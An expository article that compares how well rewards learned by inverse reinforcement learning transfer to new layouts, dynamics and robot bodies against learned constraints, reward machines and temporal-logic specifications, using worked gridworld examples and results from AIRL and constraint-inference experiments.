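# Do learned constraints and task specifications transfer better than learned rewards?

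## What is carried over, and what a fair comparison requires

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods for programming a machine by example. A person or another machine performs a task several times, and an algorithm learns from the recordings. The simplest thing it can learn is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Other methods infer what explains the demonstrator's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, by assuming that the demonstrator was trying to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a constraint, a rule about what the demonstrator may and may not do. Other methods infer a small automaton or a logical formula. IRL and ICRL are called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting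 from a reward and searching for a policy by trial and error.

People learn rewards, constraints and task specifications mostly so that they can reuse them. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They were comparing rewards with policies. Later papers argue in much the same way that constraints, automata and formulas transfer to new tasks, environments and robots better than rewards do. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what is transferred, where it is transferred to, and what the reward learner had to work with.

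### One errand in four notations

For example, an office robot might have to fetch coffee from a machine and deliver it to a desk without ever crossing a patch of wet floor. The floor is a grid, and the robot's state $s$ consists of its tile and whether it is carrying coffee. Its action $a$ is a step in some direction, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state given $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

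A **scalar reward** for the errand gives the robot +1 when it reaches the desk with the coffee and $-k$ each time it steps on a wet tile. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, so it will step on a wet tile whenever the detour would lose more discounted reward. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, the short route crosses one wet tile on step 5 and delivers on step 10, and the dry route delivers on step 20. The detour loses $0.95^{10} - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.24$ of discounted reward and the wet tile loses $0.95^5 k \approx 0.77k$, so the robot takes the dry route if $k$ is above roughly 0.31. In another office, where the short route is the same but the dry route takes 40 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.61. A penalty of 0.5 therefore keeps the robot off the wet tile in the first office but not in the second.

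A **cost function with a budget** splits the errand in two. The task reward keeps only the +1 for delivery. A separate function $c(s,a)$ equals 1 when a step lands on a wet tile and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define in essentially this form (they add a bonus for randomness in the policy):

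$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\epsilon$ the budget. With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard, and the robot may never touch a wet tile. With $\epsilon > 0$ it is soft, and the robot may incur high costs if they are unlikely enough to keep the expected cost within budget. Without discounting, a budget of 0.05 lets it cross one wet tile in one run out of twenty. The length of the dry route no longer affects which behavior is acceptable. If there is no dry route, a robot under the hard constraint stays where it is and gets no reward.

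A **reward machine** is a finite automaton that reads events and gives reward according to its current state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, introduce it with nearly the same errand, except that their robot must avoid breaking decorations. For the wet floor, the machine has a starting state $u_0$ ("no coffee yet"), a second state $u_1$ ("has coffee") and an end state. The event *coffee* moves it from $u_0$ to $u_1$ with reward 0. The event *desk* moves it from $u_1$ to the end with reward 1. The event *wet* moves it from either state to the end with reward 0. The robot's own state no longer needs to record whether it has coffee, because the machine state records this. The same step onto the desk tile gives 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, so the reward depends on history if we consider only tiles, but it is an ordinary reward function of the pair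 (tile, machine state). Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a finite machine cannot base reward on how many times the robot has visited a place.

A **temporal logic formula** is a statement that is true or false of a whole trajectory. It uses operators such as $\Diamond$ (eventually), $\Box$ (always) and $\mathcal{U}$ (until), and for the coffee errand it could read

$$\Diamond(\textit{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{desk}) \;\wedge\; \Box\neg\textit{wet},$$

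that is, at some point coffee and from there at some point the desk, and never the wet floor. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give the first half as the pattern for tasks done in sequence and the second as the pattern for avoidance. The robot maximises the probability that the formula comes out true.

The formula and the machine above are not quite equivalent, because the machine stops reading at delivery, while $\Box\neg\textit{wet}$ still forbids the puddle afterwards. The formula that matches the machine is $\neg\textit{wet}\;\mathcal{U}\,(\textit{coffee} \wedge (\neg\textit{wet}\;\mathcal{U}\,\textit{desk}))$. An algorithm cannot use demonstrations that end at the desk to infer which of the two formulas the demonstrator intended, because the difference would show up only on a later errand. Both notations also need a labelling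 function, which maps raw states to events such as *wet*, and the accuracy of the labels in a new building limits how well either notation works there.

An objective written in one notation also cannot always be translated into another. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) orders 17 ways of stating an objective by what each can express. It starts from the known result that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the current state and action.

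### What changes, and what the robot relearns

The source is the setting where the demonstrator performed, and the target is the new setting. They can differ in several ways, and each difference creates a different difficulty for transferring a rule such as "no wet floor".

| Change | In the office | What the learned rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| New task reward | Fetch the mail instead of the coffee | The rule applies to the new errand too |
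| New layout | Another floor, with the puddle somewhere else | The rule refers to wetness and not to tile coordinates |
| New dynamics | Worn wheels that slide | The rule marks the puddle itself, and not the distance at which the old robot had to brake |
| New embodiment | A four-legged robot | Both bodies supply the measurements that the rule reads |

Embodiment means the robot's shape, joints, sensors and motors, and the dynamics that follow from them, so a new body brings new dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning tends to recover the states from which a violation has become unavoidable. Those states depend on how the demonstrator's body moves, so a learned constraint may not transfer to a body with different dynamics.

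Some experiments change several of these at once, which makes a failure hard to trace. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) were more careful in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, testing a learned constraint in gridworlds with nothing changed, then with new goals in the same kind of grid, then with new dynamics. For the new dynamics, they removed the randomness that had sent the agent's moves astray 20% of the time in training.

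"Transfer" has two meanings. In the more common one, the learned object stays fixed and the robot trains a new policy under it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) does this by freezing a constraint learned from one simulated robot and training a different robot under it. This requires access to the target, or to a simulator of it, and an optimiser that works. If the new policy turns out badly, the fault may lie with the optimiser. In the other meaning, the robot uses its old policy in the target without further training. Lindner and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, which stores the demonstrators' policies and picks whichever scores best on the new reward. It cannot do a task that nobody demonstrated, and a policy that was safe under the old dynamics may not be safe under the new ones. Beating a reused policy is good evidence that some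 abstraction helps, but not that a constraint is a better abstraction than a reward, since a learned reward also lets the robot retrain.

### Why the claim sounds right

The intuition that constraints transfer better than rewards comes from rules like speed limits. Anwar and colleagues observe that many constraints belong to the environment and are the same for every agent in it. Suppose one driver is going to work and another is going to the airport in a different car. The same speed limit applies to both, so a limit inferred from the first driver should also work for the second. The first driver's reward is of little use for the airport trip because it includes getting to work.

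That argument depends on the rule holding in the target. A speed limit still holds on the same road, but a rule to avoid a puddle no longer applies once the puddle dries.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this intuition with a small example. A designer knows the task reward. The shortest path passes through a state $s^c$ and earns 10, the second shortest avoids $s^c$ and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. This could be because $s^c$ is off limits, or because passing through it incurs a penalty of $1+\eta$ for some small positive $\eta$. The second explanation is a reward correction, a learned penalty added to the task reward so that the demonstrated behaviour becomes optimal without any constraint. Suppose that in a new environment the second path earns $9-2\eta$ and the first still earns 10. Under the constraint, the agent still takes the second path. Under the penalty,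 the first path earns $10-(1+\eta) = 9-\eta$, which is more than $9-2\eta$, so the agent goes through $s^c$.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example uses a penalty barely large enough to explain the demonstrations and then widens the gap to just beyond it. A penalty of 100 would have explained the same demonstrations and still worked after the change. The demonstrator's behaviour sets only a lower limit on the penalty, so in practice the result depends on how far above that limit a given algorithm sets it. The example also assumes that $s^c$ was forbidden. If the demonstrator merely disliked it and would have crossed it to save three or four points, then the constraint gives the wrong answer in a target where the detour loses five.

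Littman and colleagues argue for logic by comparing task specification to programming. If the environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the policy is the output, then the same program ought to work on every input, but reward functions don't. In their example, an agent has two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent enters a bad state that it can never leave. The aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the second action is always right, because its chance is $1-p$ and the first action's is zero. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a goal reward of 1 and a penalty $r$ for each step in a bad state, any $r$ above 0.16 produces the right choice at $p = 0.1$, but no positive penalty does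 at $p = 0.3$.

Being stuck forever incurs a total penalty of $r/(1-\gamma) = 5r$, counted from the moment of slipping, so the second action has an expected penalty of $5pr$, while the first has a certain penalty of $r$. Once $p$ exceeds 0.2, the second action has the larger expected penalty even though it is the right one, and raising $r$ only widens the gap. The formula $\neg\textit{bad}\;\mathcal{U}\;\textit{goal}$ avoids this problem because a single visit to a bad state makes it false, and further visits change nothing.

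But Littman and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage comes from one bit of memory, which compiling the formula adds to the state to record whether the agent has already touched a bad state. A reward function that uses the same bit, and gives 1 at the goal only if the bit is clear, also makes the second action better for every $p$ below 1. So the example shows that memory carries over well, but it is weaker evidence that logic carries over better than reward. Littman and colleagues also point out that classical formulas have their own weakness under new dynamics. If one action keeps the agent in a good state forever and another has a tiny chance of failure at each step, only the first satisfies "always good", but no finite number of trials guarantees that a learner can tell them apart. Their variant of the logic, in which each operator expires with a fixed probability per step, is meant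 to fix this.

Another argument for specifications is that they are easier to combine. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) calls true-or-false specifications a "powerful, flexible, and easily transferable formalism", in contrast to scalar rewards, partly because two specifications can be joined with "and", so that the robot succeeds only if it satisfies both. For example, "deliver coffee" and "keep off the wet floor" can be learned separately and then joined without any tuning. Two learned rewards must be added with weights, and different weights or discount factors can lead to very different behaviour. The same argument applies to constraints, because a limit on crossing wet tiles can be added to any errand.

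### Who supplies the task reward

Most of the evidence for learned constraints comes from experiments in which the constraint learner was given more information than a reward learner normally has. Scobee and Sastry (2019) established this setup in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the algorithm receives a model of the environment and a nominal task reward, and infers only the constraints. Anwar and colleagues removed the need for the environment model but still provided the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) algorithms generally assume observable rewards, and calls this the key difference from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

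They have a good reason for it. Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. A robot that walks around the puddle may be obeying a rule, or it may like the other corridor. Fixing the reward removes that freedom, and the way it does so is worth following through. For a candidate set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, the usual model gives an allowed trajectory $\tau$ the probability

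$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C},$$

and gives any trajectory that touches $C$ probability zero. Here $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total task reward, $\beta$ says how close the demonstrator comes to perfect choices, and $Z_C$ adds up $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all allowed trajectories. Adding a tile to $C$ strikes every trajectory through that tile out of $Z_C$. If no demonstration used the tile, the numerators stay as they were and the demonstrations become more probable. They gain most when the deleted trajectories had high reward. In effect the algorithm finds the tempting short cut that nobody took and concludes that something forbids it. Scobee and Sastry add such constraints greedily, one at a time, and look for the smallest set that explains the data.

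The algorithm needs $r$ to identify which short cuts would have earned the demonstrator more reward. If $r$ is wrong, it will misidentify them, and it is liable to mistake anything the designer left out of the task reward for a constraint. For example, if the demonstrator also avoided a meeting room because of the noise, and $r$ doesn't account for noise, the robot may learn that the room is forbidden.

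Comparing ICRL with plain IRL is awkward because when an ICRL constraint is transferred to a new robot, the experimenter also gives that robot a correct task reward. A reward learned by plain IRL has to encode both the task and the constraint, so a failure in either counts against it. If the task changes, plain IRL isn't a suitable baseline because its reward describes the old task. The sensible baseline in that case is a reward correction added to the new task reward.

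Some work departs from the usual setup, in which the reward is known and the algorithm infers the constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) objects that demonstrations do not come with an explicit task reward, and aims to recover both the reward and the constraints. Lindner and colleagues let each demonstrator pursue a different unknown reward and infer only the constraints that all the demonstrators share. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the reverse of the usual setup, in which the constraints are known and the algorithm infers the reward.

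### What a fair comparison needs

Both sides should start with the same information. If the constraint learner knows the task reward, the reward learner should know it too and learn only a correction to it. As one baseline, Anwar and colleagues adapted GAIL, an imitation method that normally doesn't use the task reward, and gave it that reward "for a fairer comparison". Lindner and colleagues tested three versions of IRL. The first infers a separate reward for each demonstrator and adds the average to the new task reward. The second infers individual rewards and a shared penalty together. The third receives each demonstrator's true reward and learns only the shared penalty, so it has information that the constraint learner lacks.

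Input features need the same care, and papers tend to say less about them. If a puddle moves, a constraint based on whether a tile is wet will still apply, while a reward based on tile coordinates won't, but swapping their inputs would reverse the result. When Anwar and colleagues transferred a constraint from a four-legged robot to a rolling point, they trained it on only the two position coordinates because the other measurements were specific to the legged robot. A reward learner in the same experiment should get the same two coordinates. Memory also counts as a feature. If an errand depends on having picked up the coffee, a reward learner given only the current tile can't represent the task.

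The reward baseline should also be strong. Many reward functions make the same demonstrations optimal, and demonstrations from a single environment often cannot separate them, so a reward learned in one environment is a weak baseline. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from earlier results that rewards do transfer when the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. Their algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics and then chooses where to ask for the next demonstration, and they prove transfer guarantees that hold for any dynamics. Three years earlier, Lindner and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL, a method from 2008, and checked an even older one in their appendix. That was reasonable for small grids, but it leaves open how a modern reward learner with varied demonstrations would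 have done. The constraint learner should then have the varied demonstrations too, because *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes much the same remedy for constraints.

Finally, an experiment has to report both violations and task reward, because a robot that stands still violates nothing. A constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator did not happen to do fits the demonstrations perfectly, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the trivial solution that constraint learners must avoid. Such a constraint is over-conservative, but it looks good on a chart of violations alone. In the transfer tests of Anwar and colleagues, both rival methods reached zero violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraints. Lindner and colleagues designed their car to fall back on a controller that waits before the intersection when their optimiser found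 no acceptable driving policy. This controller is perfectly safe but earns a return of 0, and they plotted how often the car used it.

Comparing methods by reward alone misleads in the opposite direction. In the gridworlds of Lindner and colleagues, a normalised return of 1 is the best any safe policy can reach, so a method that scores 1.2 must have violated a constraint.

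## Scalar rewards moved to a changed maze and a damaged robot

Because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, how well a learned reward transfers depends on which of them the algorithm returns.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the main source of this ambiguity in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs:

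$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy that starts in $s_0$ receives the same extra amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Engineers use this technique, called reward shaping, to speed up learning. It is a problem for IRL because someone who sees only the optimal behaviour can't tell the shaped reward from the original.

### A reward that fits only the old office

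Shaping does no harm in a new environment as long as $s'$ is the state the robot reaches there. But many algorithms learn a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so the reward contains the potential of the state that the action led to in the source environment.

Suppose a robot moves around an office with a hall, a closet and a desk. From the hall, going left takes it to the desk and going right takes it to the closet. From the closet, going left takes it back to the hall and going right runs it into a wall, so it stays in the closet. Once it reaches the desk, it stays there. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins at the desk and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best possible discounted totals are 10 from the desk, 9 from the hall and 8.1 from the closet. Using these totals as $\Phi$ gives the following rewards.

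| State and action | Next state in the source | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, left | Desk | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Hall, right | Closet | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 |
| Closet, left | Hall | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Closet, right | Closet | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81 |
| Desk, either | Desk | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under both rewards, the robot goes left from the hall and left from the closet. In a new office where the hall is mirrored, left leads to the closet and right leads to the desk. Under the true reward, the robot goes right and collects 9. Under the shaped reward, going right carries a penalty of 1.71, while going left into the closet and left again back to the hall carries none. The robot therefore shuttles between the hall and the closet and never reaches the desk.

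With a weak enough potential, the robot would still find the desk. If $\Phi$ is only a fraction $c$ of those totals, going right in the new office is worth $9 - 10.71c$ and shuttling is still worth 0, so the robot goes right whenever $c$ is below about 0.84. Unfortunately, some algorithms tend towards $c = 1$.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this happens and proposed a remedy. Their method, AIRL, trains two components against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and the learner's policy $\pi$ trains to fool it. In the simplest version, the discriminator computes the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

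$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned function that serves as the reward. Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half everywhere. That happens when $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s)$. For the kind of demonstrator this theory assumes, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, this logarithm is the advantage of the action, meaning its value compared with the value of the state. The shaped column in the table above is the same quantity for a demonstrator without the bonus. A robot that maximises it is rewarded for copying the demonstrator's actions, wherever they now lead.

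The remedy is to split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ absorbs the shaping, and only $g$ is transferred to the new environment. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. More generally, they showed that a learned state-only reward carries over to all dynamics if chains of links connect all the states in the source environment. Two states are linked when the robot can reach both in one step from some third state.

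The little office meets this condition. From the hall the robot can reach the closet and the desk, and from the closet it can reach the hall and the closet. A shaping term is the same for both actions only if all the rooms reachable from a given room have equal potentials. The closet must therefore have the same potential as both the desk and the hall, so $\Phi$ is the same everywhere and the shaping term is a constant. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a reward that produces the right policy under all dynamics must be a function of the state alone.

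The first test of the method used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally under new transition probabilities. The version that also took the action as input did only marginally better than acting at random.

Fu and colleagues then tested a maze in which a point has to reach a goal. The point must pass a wall on the left in the source maze and on the right in the target maze, while the goal stays in the same place. They used each learned reward to train a new policy in the target maze. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards led the point back along its old path, which the wall now blocked. As a baseline without retraining, they ran a policy learned with GAIL, which recovers no reward, in the target maze, and it scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial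 method that compares whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

The damaged robot was the Ant, a simulated four-legged machine trained to run forwards. In the target environment, its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. Anwar and colleagues later used the same kind of damage to test a learned constraint. With the state-only AIRL reward, the Ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs. The copied GAIL policy scored −58.8, although it had been nearly optimal on the healthy robot, and GAN-GCL scored about −44 with either kind of reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the policy trained on the AIRL reward reached about 41% of that score.

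This is good evidence that a learned reward can still work after the maze layout or robot body changes, where a copied policy fails. GAN-GCL's failures are weaker evidence about transfer, since it performed poorly even on the original tasks. The comparison with state-action AIRL is more informative because the two versions use the same algorithm and differ only in the inputs to the reward.

However, restricting the reward to states lowered scores when the environment did not change. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1839.8. On the healthy Ant the gap was smaller, 1089.3 against 1238.6. A reward that depends only on the state can't penalize an action itself, for example for the effort of a motor command. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tries to avoid the restriction by learning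 a reward over both states and actions, together with a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next.

### What a second demonstrator adds

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the same task under different dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two demonstrators are enough. They assume that both maximise the same reward plus a randomness bonus of weight $\lambda$, and that the learner knows both policies perfectly. For one demonstrator, every reward consistent with the policy has the form

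$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ can be any function of the state. This leaves one free number per state. A second demonstrator gives another expression of the same form with its own $v$. Both must equal the same reward, so setting them equal yields one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

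In the three-room office the required rank is 5. If the second demonstrator works in the office with the mirrored hall, the rank is only 4, and one ambiguity remains. Neither demonstrator's behaviour can show whether the reward includes a bonus of $k$ for every step that begins in the hall, together with a penalty of $0.9k$ for the step from the closet back to the hall. In an office where the closet is mirrored, however, the penalty applies to bumping into the wall instead of returning to the hall. If $k$ is above about 2.1, the robot again prefers shuttling to reaching the desk. When the second office has both the hall and the closet mirrored, the rank rises to 5 and the ambiguity disappears.

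The leftover constant is harmless in these endless tasks. In a task that the robot can end early, such as a delivery, adding a constant to the reward at every step can make the robot finish sooner or delay finishing, so the constant needs more care.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves by itself, such as the weather or a market price. Adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward, for example, changes nobody's choices, because nobody can influence the weather. For the same reason, getting this bonus wrong is harmless in any new environment where the robot still can't influence the weather. A reward can therefore transfer without being identified. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward compatible with two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment,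 and they show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes it easier to identify.

The rank condition is less reassuring with real data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the true reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. In the first source environment, the actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the second source environment, only one action in one state has an effect, changing the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward.

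With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner could easily accept the exact opposite of the true reward. Neither demonstrator had much influence over the states, so the first is optimal under this reversed reward and the second is very nearly optimal. In a new environment where actions do matter, the reversed reward leads the agent away from the state it should seek.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how much two environments differ in the shaping terms they leave undetermined. If the angle is tiny, the learner needs extremely accurate demonstrations to make use of the difference. They prove that a reward learned from at least two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, up to an error that depends on how well the reward explains the demonstrations. With a single demonstrator, they guarantee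 transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

### When the demonstrator was under a constraint

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, studies a learner that knows the constraint and infers the reward. One of its examples has a single state and two actions. The true reward is 0 for the first action and 2 for the second, and a rule limits the second to 75% of choices. With the usual bonus for randomness, the demonstrator would choose the second action 88% of the time if there were no limit, so it chooses it the maximum 75% of the time.

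A plain IRL algorithm that ignores the rule infers from the 75–25 split that the second action is better by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, when the true difference is 2. This reward reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, but it includes the effect of the constraint. If the rule is lifted in the target, the agent therefore still chooses the second action 75% of the time, whereas the demonstrator would choose it 88% of the time.

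Even a learner that knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because a demonstrator with any larger preference would also have stopped at 75%. The paper proves that a reward transfers to all nearby dynamics and all possible budgets if and only if the learner has identified it up to a constant. One constrained demonstrator is never enough for this when the reward can take any value at each state and action. Restricting the reward to features that can't reproduce either a shaping term or the known cost function is sufficient, the paper shows.

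### Choosing among rewards, and choosing where to watch

If more demonstrations aren't available, the learner has to choose among the rewards that remain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many algorithms return any one of them without ensuring that it is right. A cautious alternative is to pick the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, but this can be hard to compute and too conservative. They prefer to minimise the average loss over a bounded set of compatible rewards.

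This requires only one reward. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over a set of rewards equals its return under their average, the centroid. The robot can therefore plan with the centroid under a new cost budget as well as new dynamics.

The result depends on which set of rewards is averaged. A common choice lets every entry of the reward range uniformly between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others. They construct sets in which every policy the demonstrator might show is optimal for the same volume of rewards, and derive formulas for the centroids. Averaging is a sensible way to act when the true reward is unknown, but it can't supply information that the demonstrations lacked, so the robot may still do badly if the true reward is far from the centroid.

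*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) considers a harder case, in which both the goal and the dynamics change. The learner has seen demonstrations of the target goal under other dynamics, and of another goal under the target dynamics, but none that combine the target goal and the target dynamics. The method trains one neural network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal. For each stage of the task, it averages the representations of the demonstrators' states. The reward for a new state is its similarity to the average for the target dynamics plus its similarity to the average for the target goal.

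On four simulated robots, policies trained on ConTraIRL's rewards reached 93% to 97% of the demonstrator's return on unseen pairs of dynamics and goal. TraIRL, an earlier method with one shared representation, reached 50% to 57%. When only the dynamics changed, both methods reached 96% to 98%, so separating the two factors helped when both changed. In simulated assistive tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch, with new combinations of task and obstacles, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the next best method.

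These results relied on a good deal of information from the target. The environment provides labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and training includes 20% of the states from one demonstration in the target. On Half-Cheetah, cutting that sample to 10% lowered the normalised return from 0.95 to 0.53. The return fell to 0.27 with 5% and to 0.04 with no target states. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work. Fu and colleagues froze their reward before moving it, so their lower score on the damaged Ant came from a test that was harder in one respect.

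Villin and colleagues return to a fixed reward with changing dynamics, and measure how much the source of the demonstrations matters. After a warm-up cycle through the environments, their algorithm chooses the environment for each demonstration that is expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one experiment they generated small random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and tested the results on 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100; lower is better. Rewards transfer poorly between every pair of source environments in the "uniform" sets, while some pairs in the "mixed" sets are much more alike than others.

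| What the learner carries over | Uniform | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, chosen actively after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy trained to be robust to varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

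With demonstrations from one environment, the learned reward did worse than a copied policy in both cases. Fu and colleagues found the opposite, but the rewards were different. Villin and colleagues let the reward take a separate value for every state and action, so it could include any of the shaping described above. They did not test a state-only reward.

In the uniform sets, varied demonstrations reduced the loss from 18.18 to about 3, and letting the algorithm choose the environments instead of taking them in turn made little difference. The selection method mattered more in the mixed sets. It also mattered with 100 random mazes, where active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes with unreachable goals. When such a maze is open, a demonstrator's random wandering shows that no ordinary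 square is better than another.

More demonstrations don't always help. Villin and colleagues bound the loss in a new environment by two terms, and only the first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward that matter in the target environment but can't be learned from any of the source environments, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. Their proofs and tests cover small environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so they don't yet show how well this would work on a robot like the Ant.

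### When a scalar reward transfers

A scalar reward has a good chance of transferring to a new layout or body if the task stays the same and both the learned reward and the true reward depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends on actions, the learner needs demonstrations under dynamics that differ in the right ways, or a target setting close to the original. Both cases also require that the robot can retrain and that states mean the same thing in both settings. Methods that learn rewards from video across robot bodies first learn a shared representation, which is meant to relax this last requirement.

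A state-only reward is therefore a stronger baseline to compare with a learned constraint than a state-action reward from a single environment. A wall, a puddle or a forbidden region is a property of states, so a state-only reward can penalize entering it.

All the theorems here also assume that the demonstrator was maximising a reward and that any constraint on it was known. If the demonstrator was instead obeying an unknown rule, there may be no finite penalty that reproduces its choices in every office, and identifying a reward up to a constant does not solve this problem.

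## A position constraint moved from a four-legged robot to other bodies

Fu and colleagues moved a learned reward from a healthy Ant to one with two disabled legs. Four years later, at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anwar and colleagues reported a similar experiment with a learned constraint. They also applied the constraint to a robot with a different body and task. They made an early and direct claim that learned constraints transfer, describing them as "transferable to new agents that may have different morphologies and/or reward functions".

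### Learning where the Ant may not go

The Ant's state consists of 113 numbers and its action of eight. Anwar and colleagues rewarded it for moving away from its starting point in any direction. Walking backwards is easier for this robot than walking forwards, so without a constraint it tends to back away. Anwar and colleagues prohibited it from going more than three units behind the start ($x < -3$). An agent that obeyed this constraint provided 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each.

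Scobee and Sastry's greedy search considers forbidden state-action pairs one at a time, which isn't feasible when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replaced the search with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ whose output is near 1 if the action is allowed and near 0 if it is forbidden. For a whole run $\tau$, $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the values at each step.

Training alternates between the policy and the network. The learner first looks for a policy that earns as much task reward as possible while keeping the expected cost, $1-\zeta$, close to zero. The network then changes its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable:

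$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

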